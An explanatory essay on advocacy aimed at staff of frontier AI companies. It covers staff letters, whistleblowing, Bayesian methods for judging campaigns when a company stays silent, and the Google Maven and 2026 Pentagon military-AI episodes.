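# What Advocacy Aimed at Employees of Frontier AI Companies Achieves

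## How outsiders try to influence AI company staff

Employee-directed advocacy is an attempt to change what a company does by persuading, informing or supporting the people who work there. The advocates may be campaigners, nonprofits or academics outside the company, or a few employees appealing to their colleagues. Much of this advocacy is now aimed at staff of frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general AI models.

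*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) begins its account in 2013 with the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Belfield found that activism inside large technology companies increased in 2018, the year Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Outside advocacy has since become a career. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists meetings with AI company employees among an advocate's possible tasks. It adds that these employees spend a lot of time on Twitter and Substack, where outsiders can reach them without asking the company.

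### What advocates ask of staff

Advocates ask staff to sign a statement, question their leaders, refuse a task, report a concern or resign. What an employee risks by agreeing depends largely on the request.

Signing a letter is usually the easiest action for employees to take. In July 2026, about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed one asking the US government for regulation, as Washenko reported in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026).

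Employees can question leaders' decisions in meetings or on internal message boards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). In autumn 2026 Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the second half. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, attributes this to the employees. Brockman said the matter had become "so much of a distraction", as quoted in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). His explanation is compatible with Lovely's account, because angry colleagues could have been the distraction, but he was also facing public criticism.

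Belfield's survey includes a clear example of refusal from universities. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not do such work. The signers were outside collaborators, so they risked losing joint projects, which is less than the wages an engineer risks by turning down an assignment at work.

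Reporting a concern is whistleblowing when the employee tells someone able to act on suspected wrongdoing or danger. Four terms recur in discussions of it:

- An internal reporting channel is a company's formal route for such reports, for instance a compliance office, a board committee or a hotline like the anonymous one that OpenAI set up, which Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* mentions.
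- External disclosure means taking the concern outside the company, to a regulator, legislator, journalist or similar body.
- Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm that someone suffers for having reported a concern.
- A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company, often in return for money or shares. It can keep people quiet after they have left.

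Resigning is the biggest sacrifice advocates ask of employees, and it can be done publicly or quietly. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years with a public warning about "gambling with our lives", as Huamani reported in *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Counting departures overstates protest, though. Tech Brew's (2026) list of exits in February 2026 included two xAI co-founders who posted friendly farewells and whom Elon Musk implied he had pushed out. Tech Brew also acknowledged that turnover at big technology firms is normal. Some advocates instead ask people not to take the job at all. The post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* calls assisting frontier research "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make".

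### Why staff might matter

Part of the case for targeting staff is that AI researchers are scarce. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in 2019 that there were not enough researchers to go round and that "researchers individually have a lot of power". Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, but acknowledges that the number has grown. Pay also suggests scarcity. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*. In Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026), an OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

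The other part is knowledge, since outsiders mostly learn of a dangerous result when a company publishes it. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote that people in their work "see risks before anyone else" (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point hardly depends on their word, because whoever runs the tests sees the results first.

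A much older theory describes what employees can do with their scarcity and knowledge. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of a declining organisation can either leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to repair it through complaints or proposals, which he called voice. Managers learn from exit that something is wrong, and voice can also help them identify the problem.

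Hirschman expected leaving and speaking up to compete, because people who can leave easily have less reason to argue. In his example of a declining state school, the parents who care most about quality move their children first, so the school loses the people who could have said where it was failing. The same could happen at an AI company. If the researchers most worried about safety resign, those who remain are on average less worried, and managers hear fewer objections. This is a serious argument against blanket calls to quit. Hirschman later qualified the theory after studying East Germany in 1989, where mass emigration led people who wanted to stay to protest. Coxon's resignation looks a little like that, since several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, according to Curi.

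The possibility of exit can also matter when nobody leaves, because a complaint carries more weight if managers believe that the people complaining would otherwise quit and that losing them would hurt. Belfield described this as bargaining power, meaning each side's ability to harm the other by not agreeing and to withstand the harm to itself. He thought AI staff were well placed in most respects. Their employers sold products that needed constant upkeep, mostly to the public, whose opinion mattered. Staff were hard to replace, their skills were in short supply, and they were fairly willing to act together. The lack of unions and the wide use of non-disclosure agreements weakened their position. A small British survey that he cited found that 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

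### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023 is the clearest example of the force of a credible threat to leave. On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". By Monday, staff were signing a letter that threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Tech Monitor initially reported 505 signatures out of 700 employees. Later that day, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported more than 700 out of 770. By the end of the day, the count was 747 out of 770, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), though some accounts say 745.

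The signers could get jobs elsewhere. Microsoft had committed on Sunday to hiring any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow Altman, and the head of Salesforce offered to match researchers' salaries. The directors still held out through Monday and were ready to test whether people would really quit. Altman was back as chief executive by Wednesday, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him remained on the new board.

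The employees' threat to leave may have been less real than it looked. Microsoft's promise was only verbal, and a current employee said that nobody wanted to work there, according to Wccftech. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* relays a Business Insider report in which a former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Both accounts are second-hand and rest on anonymous sources. If they are right, a threat to leave can work even when most people don't mean it, provided the other side is unwilling to risk testing it.

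The OpenAI employees' letter supporting Altman is a poor precedent for anyone who wants staff to restrain a company. Its signers were defending their chief executive and objecting to how the directors had acted. They did not ask OpenAI to be more careful. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, a deal that Fortune (2023) described as "as good as dead" without Altman. OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back too, and some were exploring legal action. Some employees reportedly felt pressured to sign. An appeal for more caution would usually lack the financial incentive and the support from the chief executive and investors that this letter had.

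### From an appeal to a company decision

An ordinary appeal from outside starts from a much weaker position. To succeed, it must reach employees, some of them must come to believe it, some of those who believe it must act, and the company must decide differently as a result.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 5,000 staff and an appeal reaches 30% of them, or 1,500 people. If it persuades 10% of those, or 150 people, and 20% of the persuaded act, then 30 people act, or 0.6% of the workforce. Doubling any one of the three percentages would double the result, but some have more room to increase than others.

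| Link | Starting share | People who act if the share rises by ten points | People who act if the share were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 30% | 40 | 100 |
| Belief | 10% | 60 | 300 |
| Action | 20% | 45 | 150 |

Belief matters most here because it is the weakest of the three. Reaching every employee without persuading a larger share of them would get only 100 people to act, while persuading everyone the campaign already reached would get 300. With other starting numbers, a different factor could matter most. Reach was a problem at Google in spring 2026. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to a DeepMind researcher, some colleagues did not know about a staff letter against a new Pentagon deal. Results also depend on how much the campaign asks of people. If 20% of persuaded employees would sign a letter but only 1%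 would resign, the original campaign would yield 30 signatures or one or two resignations.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that each employee decides alone. The number of signatures in 2023 rose by more than 200 in a day, and each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign. Appeals from colleagues can do far better than the invented example. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 letter, roughly 9% of a workforce of about 4,500.

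If the fourth link fails, the other three have no effect. Persuading more employees makes no difference, for example, if managers would ignore 300 signatures as readily as 30. In that case, who acts may matter more than how many do, since thirty signatures from the group that designs the next model are harder to overlook than thirty scattered across sales and support. Outsiders also see less of this link than of the others. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. A company spokesperson said that what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology drove its policy. Sources close to the companies said that executives were also responding to a political backlash.

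### Doubts about staff leverage

Many sceptics point out that people who join a frontier AI company have already decided that the work is acceptable. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that institutional pressure then distorts how they think. This is a good reason to expect advocacy to change few employees' beliefs, though not none. Workers at leading AI companies had significant private worries about safety well before the recent letters, as Perrigo reported in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (2024). In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (late 2025), Reis wrote that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened, but a thousand of them signed the regulation letter the following summer.

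Shares are a harder problem because an employee whose wealth is mostly company stock loses money if the company slows down. In 2023 that interest helped keep the signers together. The usual reply, that well-paid people can afford to leave, applies best to employees who have already sold some shares and much less to those whose stock is still locked up. Owning shares probably weakens appeals to delay a product much more than appeals for something that costs the company little, such as publishing a policy.

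Brookings argues that staff have power, but concedes that others will replace those who resign, often with similar ideas, and that leaders control the budgets. Replacing a senior researcher still takes time, and a doctorate takes years, so a sudden group departure can hurt a company even if it eventually fills every post, though one person leaving quietly is unlikely to. People who leave may also start a competitor, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic, and people disagree about whether that makes the industry more careful or only more crowded.

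The newest reason to doubt employees' leverage is that AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, and a company that needs fewer engineers has less to fear from losing them. A former Google employee told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that managers hoped AI might replace engineers. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Five months later Curi described a small group of elite researchers with extraordinary influence over their employers. Both accounts can be true, because leverage seems to have shifted from the many people who write software to the few who decide what to train and how. Even those few have limited leverage, since OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers the day before Curi's article appeared. Their leverage would shrink further if AI systems took over the research as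 well.

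## Judging an effect when the company does not respond

When campaigners appeal to a company's employees, the company often takes no public action and makes no public statement in response. This is weak evidence that the appeal failed, though campaigners who conclude that it did could be right.

Companies have reasons to change quietly, since publicising a concession may encourage the next demand and managers may have to explain why they didn't act sooner. Some companies announce a change but deny that the campaign caused it. OpenAI said that a revision of its whistleblowing policy was already under way, which may be such a denial or may simply be accurate. Activists also sometimes see no results for years, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on research by the sociologist Sarah Soule.

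Companies may also shift an activity to less visible channels. McDonnell and Werner found in *Into the Dark* that after a boycott, the targeted companies' political action committees gave less to election campaigns, but the companies' chief executives gave more of their own money and the companies spent more on lobbying. Someone who checked only the committees' donations would have counted the boycott as a success.

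### What silence does to an estimate

An advocate can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, to measure how little a company's silence proves. Here, a campaign "worked" if the company made a change it would not otherwise have made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advocate thinks a campaign had a 20% chance of working, and expects the company to stay silent 60% of the time if it worked and 90% if it did not.

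Among 100 such campaigns, 20 work, and 12 of those meet with silence. The other 80 fail, and 72 of those meet with silence. So silence follows 84 campaigns, of which 12 worked:

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.72) ≈ 14%

Silence lowers the estimate only from 20% to 14%. A visible response would have raised it to 50%, because 16 of the 100 campaigns get one and eight of those work. The estimate would not rise further because companies also respond to some campaigns that fail, perhaps with a statement that commits them to nothing.

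Other inputs give very different answers:

| Chance it worked, before looking | Silence if it worked | Silence if it did not | Chance it worked, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 90% | 14% |
| 20% | 85% | 90% | 19% |
| 20% | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 5% | 60% | 90% | 3% |

The chance that a successful campaign meets with silence depends mostly on what it asked for. A company can change how its managers handle complaints without telling anyone, so silence after such a request is very weak evidence that it failed. But if campaigners asked the company to publish a policy and nothing has appeared by their deadline, that request has failed so far, even if other things may have changed inside the company. The starting estimate of whether the campaign would work matters at least as much. Two people who begin at 5% and 50% will still disagree widely after the same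 silence.

A year of silence should not be counted as twelve separate pieces of evidence. Repeating the first calculation every month would lower the estimate from 20% to about 0.2%, which would be absurd for a company with a rule against commenting on campaigns, because the same rule explains every silent month. Waiting does help if a real change would eventually show, for instance in a new employment contract or in what departing staff say. The advocate should then estimate the probability that such a change would have stayed hidden for the whole period.

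### Changes that might have come anyway

When a company does change, it might have done so without any campaign. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the advocacy.

Suppose that the chance of a certain change within a year is 30% without a campaign and 50% with one. Among 100 companies that face the campaign, 50 change. Thirty of them would have changed anyway, so the campaign accounts for the other 20:

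(0.50 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 40%

If a company changed and we have no other information, the probability that the campaign made the difference is 40%. This estimate is even more sensitive to the assumed chances than the first one. It would be only 10% if the chance of change without a campaign were 45%, and 80% if that chance were 10%. If the chance without a campaign stayed at 30% but the campaign raised it only to 35%, the estimate would be 14%.

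The formula also assumes that campaigns never backfire. Suppose this one annoyed managers at five companies so much that they dropped a change they had been planning. Then only 25 of the 50 changes would have happened anyway, and the campaign would have caused the other 25, or half. Its net effect would still be 20 changes, because it also prevented five.

A company may be more likely to change without a campaign than advocates think, and one reason is that a law may soon require the change. According to 80,000 Hours, California's SB-53, of September 2025, requires frontier AI companies to publish their safety protocols and protect whistleblowers. A company that did either around then may have been preparing to comply. But advocates helped shape the law, so they may have influenced the company through legislators even if their appeals to its staff had no effect.

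Sometimes a campaign only makes a change happen sooner. If a company publishes a policy in 2026 that it would otherwise have published in 2027, the campaign has gained a year. That may be valuable when the technology is moving quickly, but campaigners who take credit for the policy itself overstate their effect.

Several groups often press for the same thing, and 80,000 Hours observes that they may all claim partial credit. Suppose that employees and an outside group each applied enough pressure to succeed alone. Removing either one would not have changed the outcome, so neither made a difference by the counterfactual test, although together they caused the change. The business school NEOMA describes research, partly on French companies, in which activists inside and outside the company took on distinct roles and coordinated. In such a case it makes more sense to judge the alliance as a whole.

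### Starting figures from protests and boycotts

Both calculations need a starting figure. Research on AI companies can't provide one yet, but researchers have written more about protests against other businesses.

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, examined boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and attention had a larger effect if the company's reputation had recently declined. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), which describes King's later work on boycotts from the same years, reports 133 boycotts targeting 177 firms, with a concession in about 25% of cases.

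King's figure of 25% is probably too high a prior for an appeal to AI company staff, because it covers boycotts that had already reached the national press, and most appeals never do. It also includes concessions that companies might have made anyway. If campaigns caused 40% of the changes that followed them, as in the invented example, only about 10% of these boycotts would have caused a concession. A request that takes little effort to meet, such as publishing a document, might succeed more often than that, while a request to delay a profitable model would probably succeed much less often.

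Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) also quotes King as saying that the typical boycott has little effect on sales. He found that media attention predicted a boycott's success better than the number of petition signatures. He suggested that companies might now do better to wait, because so many boycotts compete for attention. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports that Danye Wang, an accounting researcher, used store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms between 2018 and 2020 to study how customers responded to such pressure on companies, and concluded that it rarely succeeds. Wang thought that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power.

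An effect on share prices can be measured more exactly, but it matters less to campaigners. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) builds on King and Soule's earlier study of 342 protests against listed US companies between 1962 and 1990, all reported in the *New York Times*. King and Soule estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market, using the 239 days before the period they were studying. They then added up the daily differences between actual and expected returns, from 20 days before each protest to five days after it.

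On average, shares did about 1% worse than expected. Some protests coincided with other company news, such as earnings announcements or lawsuits. When King and Soule left those out, 274 protests remained and the average shortfall was 0.4%. Over a two-day window, the shortfall was about 0.3% with or without those protests. So the effect seems real, but its size depends on the choice of protests and dates. Protests about labour or consumer issues had larger effects than others, and so did those with longer newspaper coverage. The number of protesters made no statistically detectable difference.

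In the later boycott data, share prices fell by about half a percent after the announcement and by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School. These falls suggest that investors noticed, but they do not show that managers changed their conduct. Share prices also can't be used to judge the effect on a company that isn't publicly traded.

Even a visible response may not be a concession. Soule (2021) separated concrete concessions from symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures in a slide presentation, *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* McDonnell and King describe how companies under attack advertise their good deeds, which dilutes the criticism without answering it. In an example from King's boycott data, a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes that it considered immoral. After two months, the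 company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". An AI company could similarly respond to a complaint about its treatment of whistleblowers by announcing a grant for safety research, and it would be a mistake to count that as a success.

### How far this applies to employees

Most of this evidence concerns outsiders, such as consumers and protesters. E-International Relations' *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?* explains that the management researchers Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta place activists on a spectrum from insiders to outsiders, according to how much they know about the organisation and how much they depend on it. Employees know whom to persuade and which arguments will work. They also depend on the company for their pay and careers, so they risk more in open conflict than outsiders do.

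In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Briscoe and Gupta report that employee activists mostly choose quiet persuasion over disruption because they think it is safer and more effective. They argue that it probably is more effective inside organisations. If so, people who judge by public events will miss much of what employees achieve, because quiet persuasion leaves little evidence. Outsiders may also misjudge what motivates staff. Kellogg Insight's *Why anger gets in the way of employee activism* reports that King and two colleagues found that moral outrage does not drive insiders to act the way it drives activists.

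Briscoe and Gupta's best-known examples had opposite outcomes. In 2019, 4,000 Amazon employees backed a shareholder resolution criticising the company's effect on the climate, and Amazon pledged to eliminate its carbon emissions by 2040. In 2018, 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Google later changed its employee handbook to discourage activism, and 45 employees documented what they described as retaliation. Briscoe and Gupta present Amazon's pledge as a response to its employees, which is plausible, but the order of events doesn't show how likely the pledge would have been without them.

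### Reconstructing one decision

General figures are only a starting point. To learn whether a particular campaign affected a company, an evaluator has to look for evidence of how the company made its decision.

Process tracing is the most systematic way to judge an effect when the company does not respond. The evaluator works out what evidence should exist if each explanation were true, then looks for it. Two kinds of test are especially useful. A "hoop" test looks for evidence that should almost certainly exist if the campaign mattered, so showing that it doesn't exist nearly rules out an effect, though finding it proves little. A "smoking gun" test looks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the campaign mattered. Finding it is close to proof, but not finding it means little, since most true explanations leave no such evidence.

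Both tests follow from Bayes' rule. The figures below are invented and again start from a 20% chance that the campaign worked:

| Evidence | Chance it exists if the campaign worked | Chance it exists if not | Estimate if it exists | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the managers who decided knew about the campaign | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Smoking gun: a memo from the time gives the campaign as the reason | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |

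Outsiders can rarely complete the hoop test in the table, because failing to find out whether managers knew does not show that they didn't. Dates are easier to check. If a company approved a change before the campaign began, the campaign did not cause it. Process tracing can also mislead if the evaluator overlooks a rival explanation. For example, a memo that mentions the campaign may look decisive until another memo shows that lawyers had already insisted on the same change.

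Contribution analysis is looser and suits cases with several causes. The evaluator first writes down how the campaign is supposed to lead to the decision. For an appeal to staff, the steps are the four already described: reach, belief, action and the company's decision. The evaluator collects evidence for each step, considers other influences such as a new law or a rival's announcement, and drafts an account of what probably happened. People with reason to disagree then criticise the draft, and the evaluator looks for more evidence where the account is weakest.

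The method usually produces a judgement about whether the campaign was one of the causes, not a percentage. The main danger is that a determined evaluator can build a plausible account around almost any sequence of events, especially if the campaign is paying for the evaluation. The method is more convincing when it identifies a step that failed. For example, if hardly any employees had heard of an appeal, the appeal is unlikely to have influenced the company through them.

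Both methods need evidence, and every source of it has gaps:

- **Archived policies.** Saved copies of web pages can show what a company changed and roughly when. 80,000 Hours mentions The Midas Project, a watchdog group that has exposed AI companies' retreats from their safety policies. Archives don't show why a company changed the text, whether anyone follows it, or what internal policies say.
- **Interviews with insiders.** Employees can describe meetings that left no public record. But those who agree to talk may be unusually unhappy or unusually proud of their own part, and confidentiality agreements keep others quiet. Participants may also disagree, as OpenAI's researchers and its spokesperson did about the company's shift on regulation.
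- **Staff surveys.** These can measure how many people heard an appeal and believed it, provided that someone also asked before the campaign. Employees who fear identification may not answer honestly or at all. Wording matters too. Briscoe and Gupta cite a survey in which 38% of employees had "spoken up to support or criticize" their employer's actions on a controversial issue, so the total includes people who defended the company.
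- **Documents released in litigation.** Emails and memos from the time are often better evidence than later recollections, because their writers had less reason to protect a story. They usually emerge years later, and only if somebody sues over a related matter. Lawyers also select the passages that help their client.

A survey can itself change a company. In 2018 a group of Nike managers informally surveyed colleagues about the workplace, and the results supported complaints of sexism and racism. According to Briscoe and Gupta, executives felt compelled to open a formal investigation, which led to the replacement of senior staff. This was a good outcome for the people who ran the survey, but it makes the survey hard to use as a neutral measure of another campaign.

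### Too few companies to compare

Medical researchers estimate what would have happened without a treatment by giving it to some patients and not others. An advocate could likewise target some companies and compare them with the rest, but this is difficult with only about six frontier AI companies, depending on which ones are counted.

Suppose campaigners choose three of the six companies at random, and all three change while none of the others does. This is the strongest result the campaign could get, but it only just reaches the 5% threshold that researchers commonly use. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so if the campaign had no effect and three companies were going to change anyway, there was a 1 in 20 chance of picking exactly those three. If two of the targeted companies change and none of the others does, the corresponding chance is 1 in 5, which is weak evidence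 of an effect.

A campaign that works would seldom produce the perfect result, in which all three targeted companies change and the other three do not. If each targeted company has a 50% chance of changing and each of the others has a 30% chance, this happens only about 4% of the time, so the comparison would miss a substantial effect about 96% of the time. Watching the same six companies for longer adds observations, but they are not independent, because the managers and habits that shaped one decision will shape the next.

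Campaigners don't choose companies at random. They may pick the one most likely to agree, which makes the campaign look more effective than it was, or the one with the worst record, which can make it look less effective. King and Soule found that protesters tended to target large companies and those that had faced protests before.

Spillover also makes an effect harder to judge, because a campaign can change organisations it never targeted. *For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds* (Briscoe, Gupta and Anner, 2016) is a study of a 2009 student campaign against the clothing maker Russell Athletic, which had closed a factory in Honduras after its workers tried to unionise. Students pressed universities to drop Russell as a supplier. More than 75 major universities, many of which had never been targets, pledged to do so unless the factory reopened, and Russell gave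 in within a year.

Briscoe and colleagues interviewed activists and administrators to find out why. Sit-ins had won over a few of the targeted universities, but administrators elsewhere disliked the idea of yielding to intimidation. The campaign spread after students brought workers from the closed factory to campuses to describe their treatment. The researchers also thought the early protests had helped by drawing attention to the issue. These interviews depend on how administrators explain themselves, and few would admit they had feared a sit-in.

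In a simple comparison, the untargeted universities that joined would have counted as evidence against the campaign. In the earlier example, suppose that news of the campaign raises the chance of change at untargeted companies from 30% to 40%. An evaluator comparing 50% with 40% would credit the campaign with a fifth of the changes at targeted companies instead of two-fifths, and with none of the extra changes at untargeted ones. Such spillover is probably strong among AI companies, because their employees move between them and sign the same letters.

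### Campaigns that nobody hears about

Looking for what famous victories had in common, which is natural with so few companies to study, can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose activists run 20 loud campaigns and 20 quiet ones, and five of each succeed. If newspapers report all five loud successes but only one quiet one, a reader who studies the known successes might conclude that loud campaigns work better, although both methods succeeded equally often.

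Research on protest has some of this bias. The boycott and protest studies described above drew their cases from newspapers. Graphika's *From Consumers to Culture Wars* examined 30 boycotts, choosing one prominent campaign a week. This is a reasonable way to study how prominent boycotts spread, but not how often boycotts work. McDonnell (2021), in a set of seminar slides titled *Do social movements improve corporate behavior?*, noted that researchers tend to concentrate on contentious activism. Similarly, a collection of 22 whistleblowing cases can include only people whose reports became known. Researchers can correct for this by starting from a list of attempts, including failures, and following all of them. Advocates could do this for their own campaigns more easily than outside researchers can.

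Even a study that includes failed campaigns can mistake luck for good tactics. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy analyst Mark Schmitt compared the US campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions. Advocates in both campaigns spent years building coalitions and support. Congress passed health reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought much of the difference might be "dumb luck", in which case it would be a mistake to conclude that others should copy the winners' tactics.

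They concluded that judging a single advocacy project is almost impossible. They argued that evaluation should be "trained judgment" by people who know the politics well, and that funders should assess organisations and whole sets of grants over a long period. Levine, in *how to evaluate advocacy*, praised the experience and reflection in their essay but described it as largely free of data. *Assessing advocacy*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, offers a more structured framework of nine conditions for judging a project, including good timing and effective champions, to complement expert judgement.

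Teles and Schmitt's pessimism seems somewhat too strong for a campaign aimed at one company. A few executives usually make the decision, so there are fewer paths of influence to trace than for a bill that must pass through hundreds of legislators. But executives, unlike legislators, don't vote in public. Trained judgement is also harder to rely on here, because the people who know these companies best often work for them, used to work for them or campaign against them.

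### What to write down before a campaign starts

Memory is unreliable once the outcome is known, and campaigners have every reason to remember their predictions kindly. An advocate should therefore date and save the following before making the first contact:

- The exact change requested, and what would count as a partial success or an empty gesture.
- The chance that the company will make the change by a fixed date without the campaign, with the reasons, including any laws on the way and any reviews that the company has announced.
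- How likely the company is to stay silent if the campaign works and if it fails.
- Copies of the company's current policies and public statements on the subject.
- How many employees already know about the issue and what they think of it, even if the only source is a small and imperfect survey.
- What comparable companies are doing, and whether their staff are likely to hear about the campaign.
- Which other groups are asking for the same thing.
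- At least one finding that would persuade the advocate that the campaign made no difference, such as proof that the company had approved the change beforehand.

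## Appeals to staff over military AI in 2018 and 2026

Google employees have twice tried to stop their company from supplying AI to the US military. Google left Project Maven in 2018, as employees wanted, but in 2026 it signed a much broader Pentagon deal that they had asked it to refuse. OpenAI also signed a Pentagon deal in 2026, but changed part of the wording three days later. Three outcomes are too few to show what makes such appeals work, but they are evidence against some of the usual explanations.

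### Project Maven

Word of Project Maven, the contract for analysing drone footage, spread inside Google in late February 2018. Employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and "enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, as Fortune (2018) reported. More than 3,000 people had signed by April and about 4,000 by mid-May. The mid-May total was 4.7% of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, based on the headcount in HotHardware's *Google Workers Resign Over Project Maven AI Designed For US Defense Department*.

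Managers argued that the software only flagged images for humans to review, and that it was open source, so the military could use it even without Google's help. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the project and hosted debates that included its opponents. In May, Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest and that the pressure seemed to have done little to sway the company.

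On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google would let the 18-month contract run until March 2019, although the petitioners had asked for immediate cancellation.

The evidence that the protest caused this decision is unusually good. Greene told staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to three people whose accounts appear in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She had defended the contract, and she was telling colleagues at the time that the opposition was the reason for dropping it, which comes close to the "smoking gun" of process tracing. Her statement doesn't show how much of the backlash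 came from staff and how much from the press, and the two are hard to separate because employees were talking to reporters.

Outside campaigners probably played a smaller part. The internal protest was already well under way in April, when the Tech Workers Coalition launched its own petition, which also asked IBM and Amazon to refuse Pentagon work.

*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage for the Pentagon. The protest therefore mattered a good deal to Google employees who did not want to work on military targeting, but probably much less to people living where the drones flew.

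### What became of the weapons pledge

In June 2018 Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

This was much narrower than the ban on warfare technology the petitioners had requested. The words "principal purpose" left room for general-purpose tools that a military might use. Google also said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

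Even so, Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract later in 2018, a decision that the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner attributes to the principles. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes in detail how he tried to hold the company to them eight years later.

Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google removed the promises on 4 February 2025, a few weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that the new text promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". This describes how Google will decide but rules out no particular use. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement and later said that nothing about the principles had changed.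 Turner's objection that the announcement and this claim could not both be true seems right.

The pledge lasted six years and eight months. That is a real achievement for a petition, but anyone evaluating the campaign in 2019 would probably have recorded the change as permanent. Google had written the policy itself and could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

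By early 2026 the Pentagon was asking AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes, including on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until Friday 27 February to agree. If it didn't, the government might label it a "supply-chain risk", a designation previously reserved for foreign companies.

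That week an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses. Its organisers said they had no connection to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The letter is therefore a clear case of outsiders addressing staff.

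The organisers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other by exploiting each one's fear that its rival would accept the terms first. They wrote that the tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). A public list of signatures was meant to show staff where the others stood.

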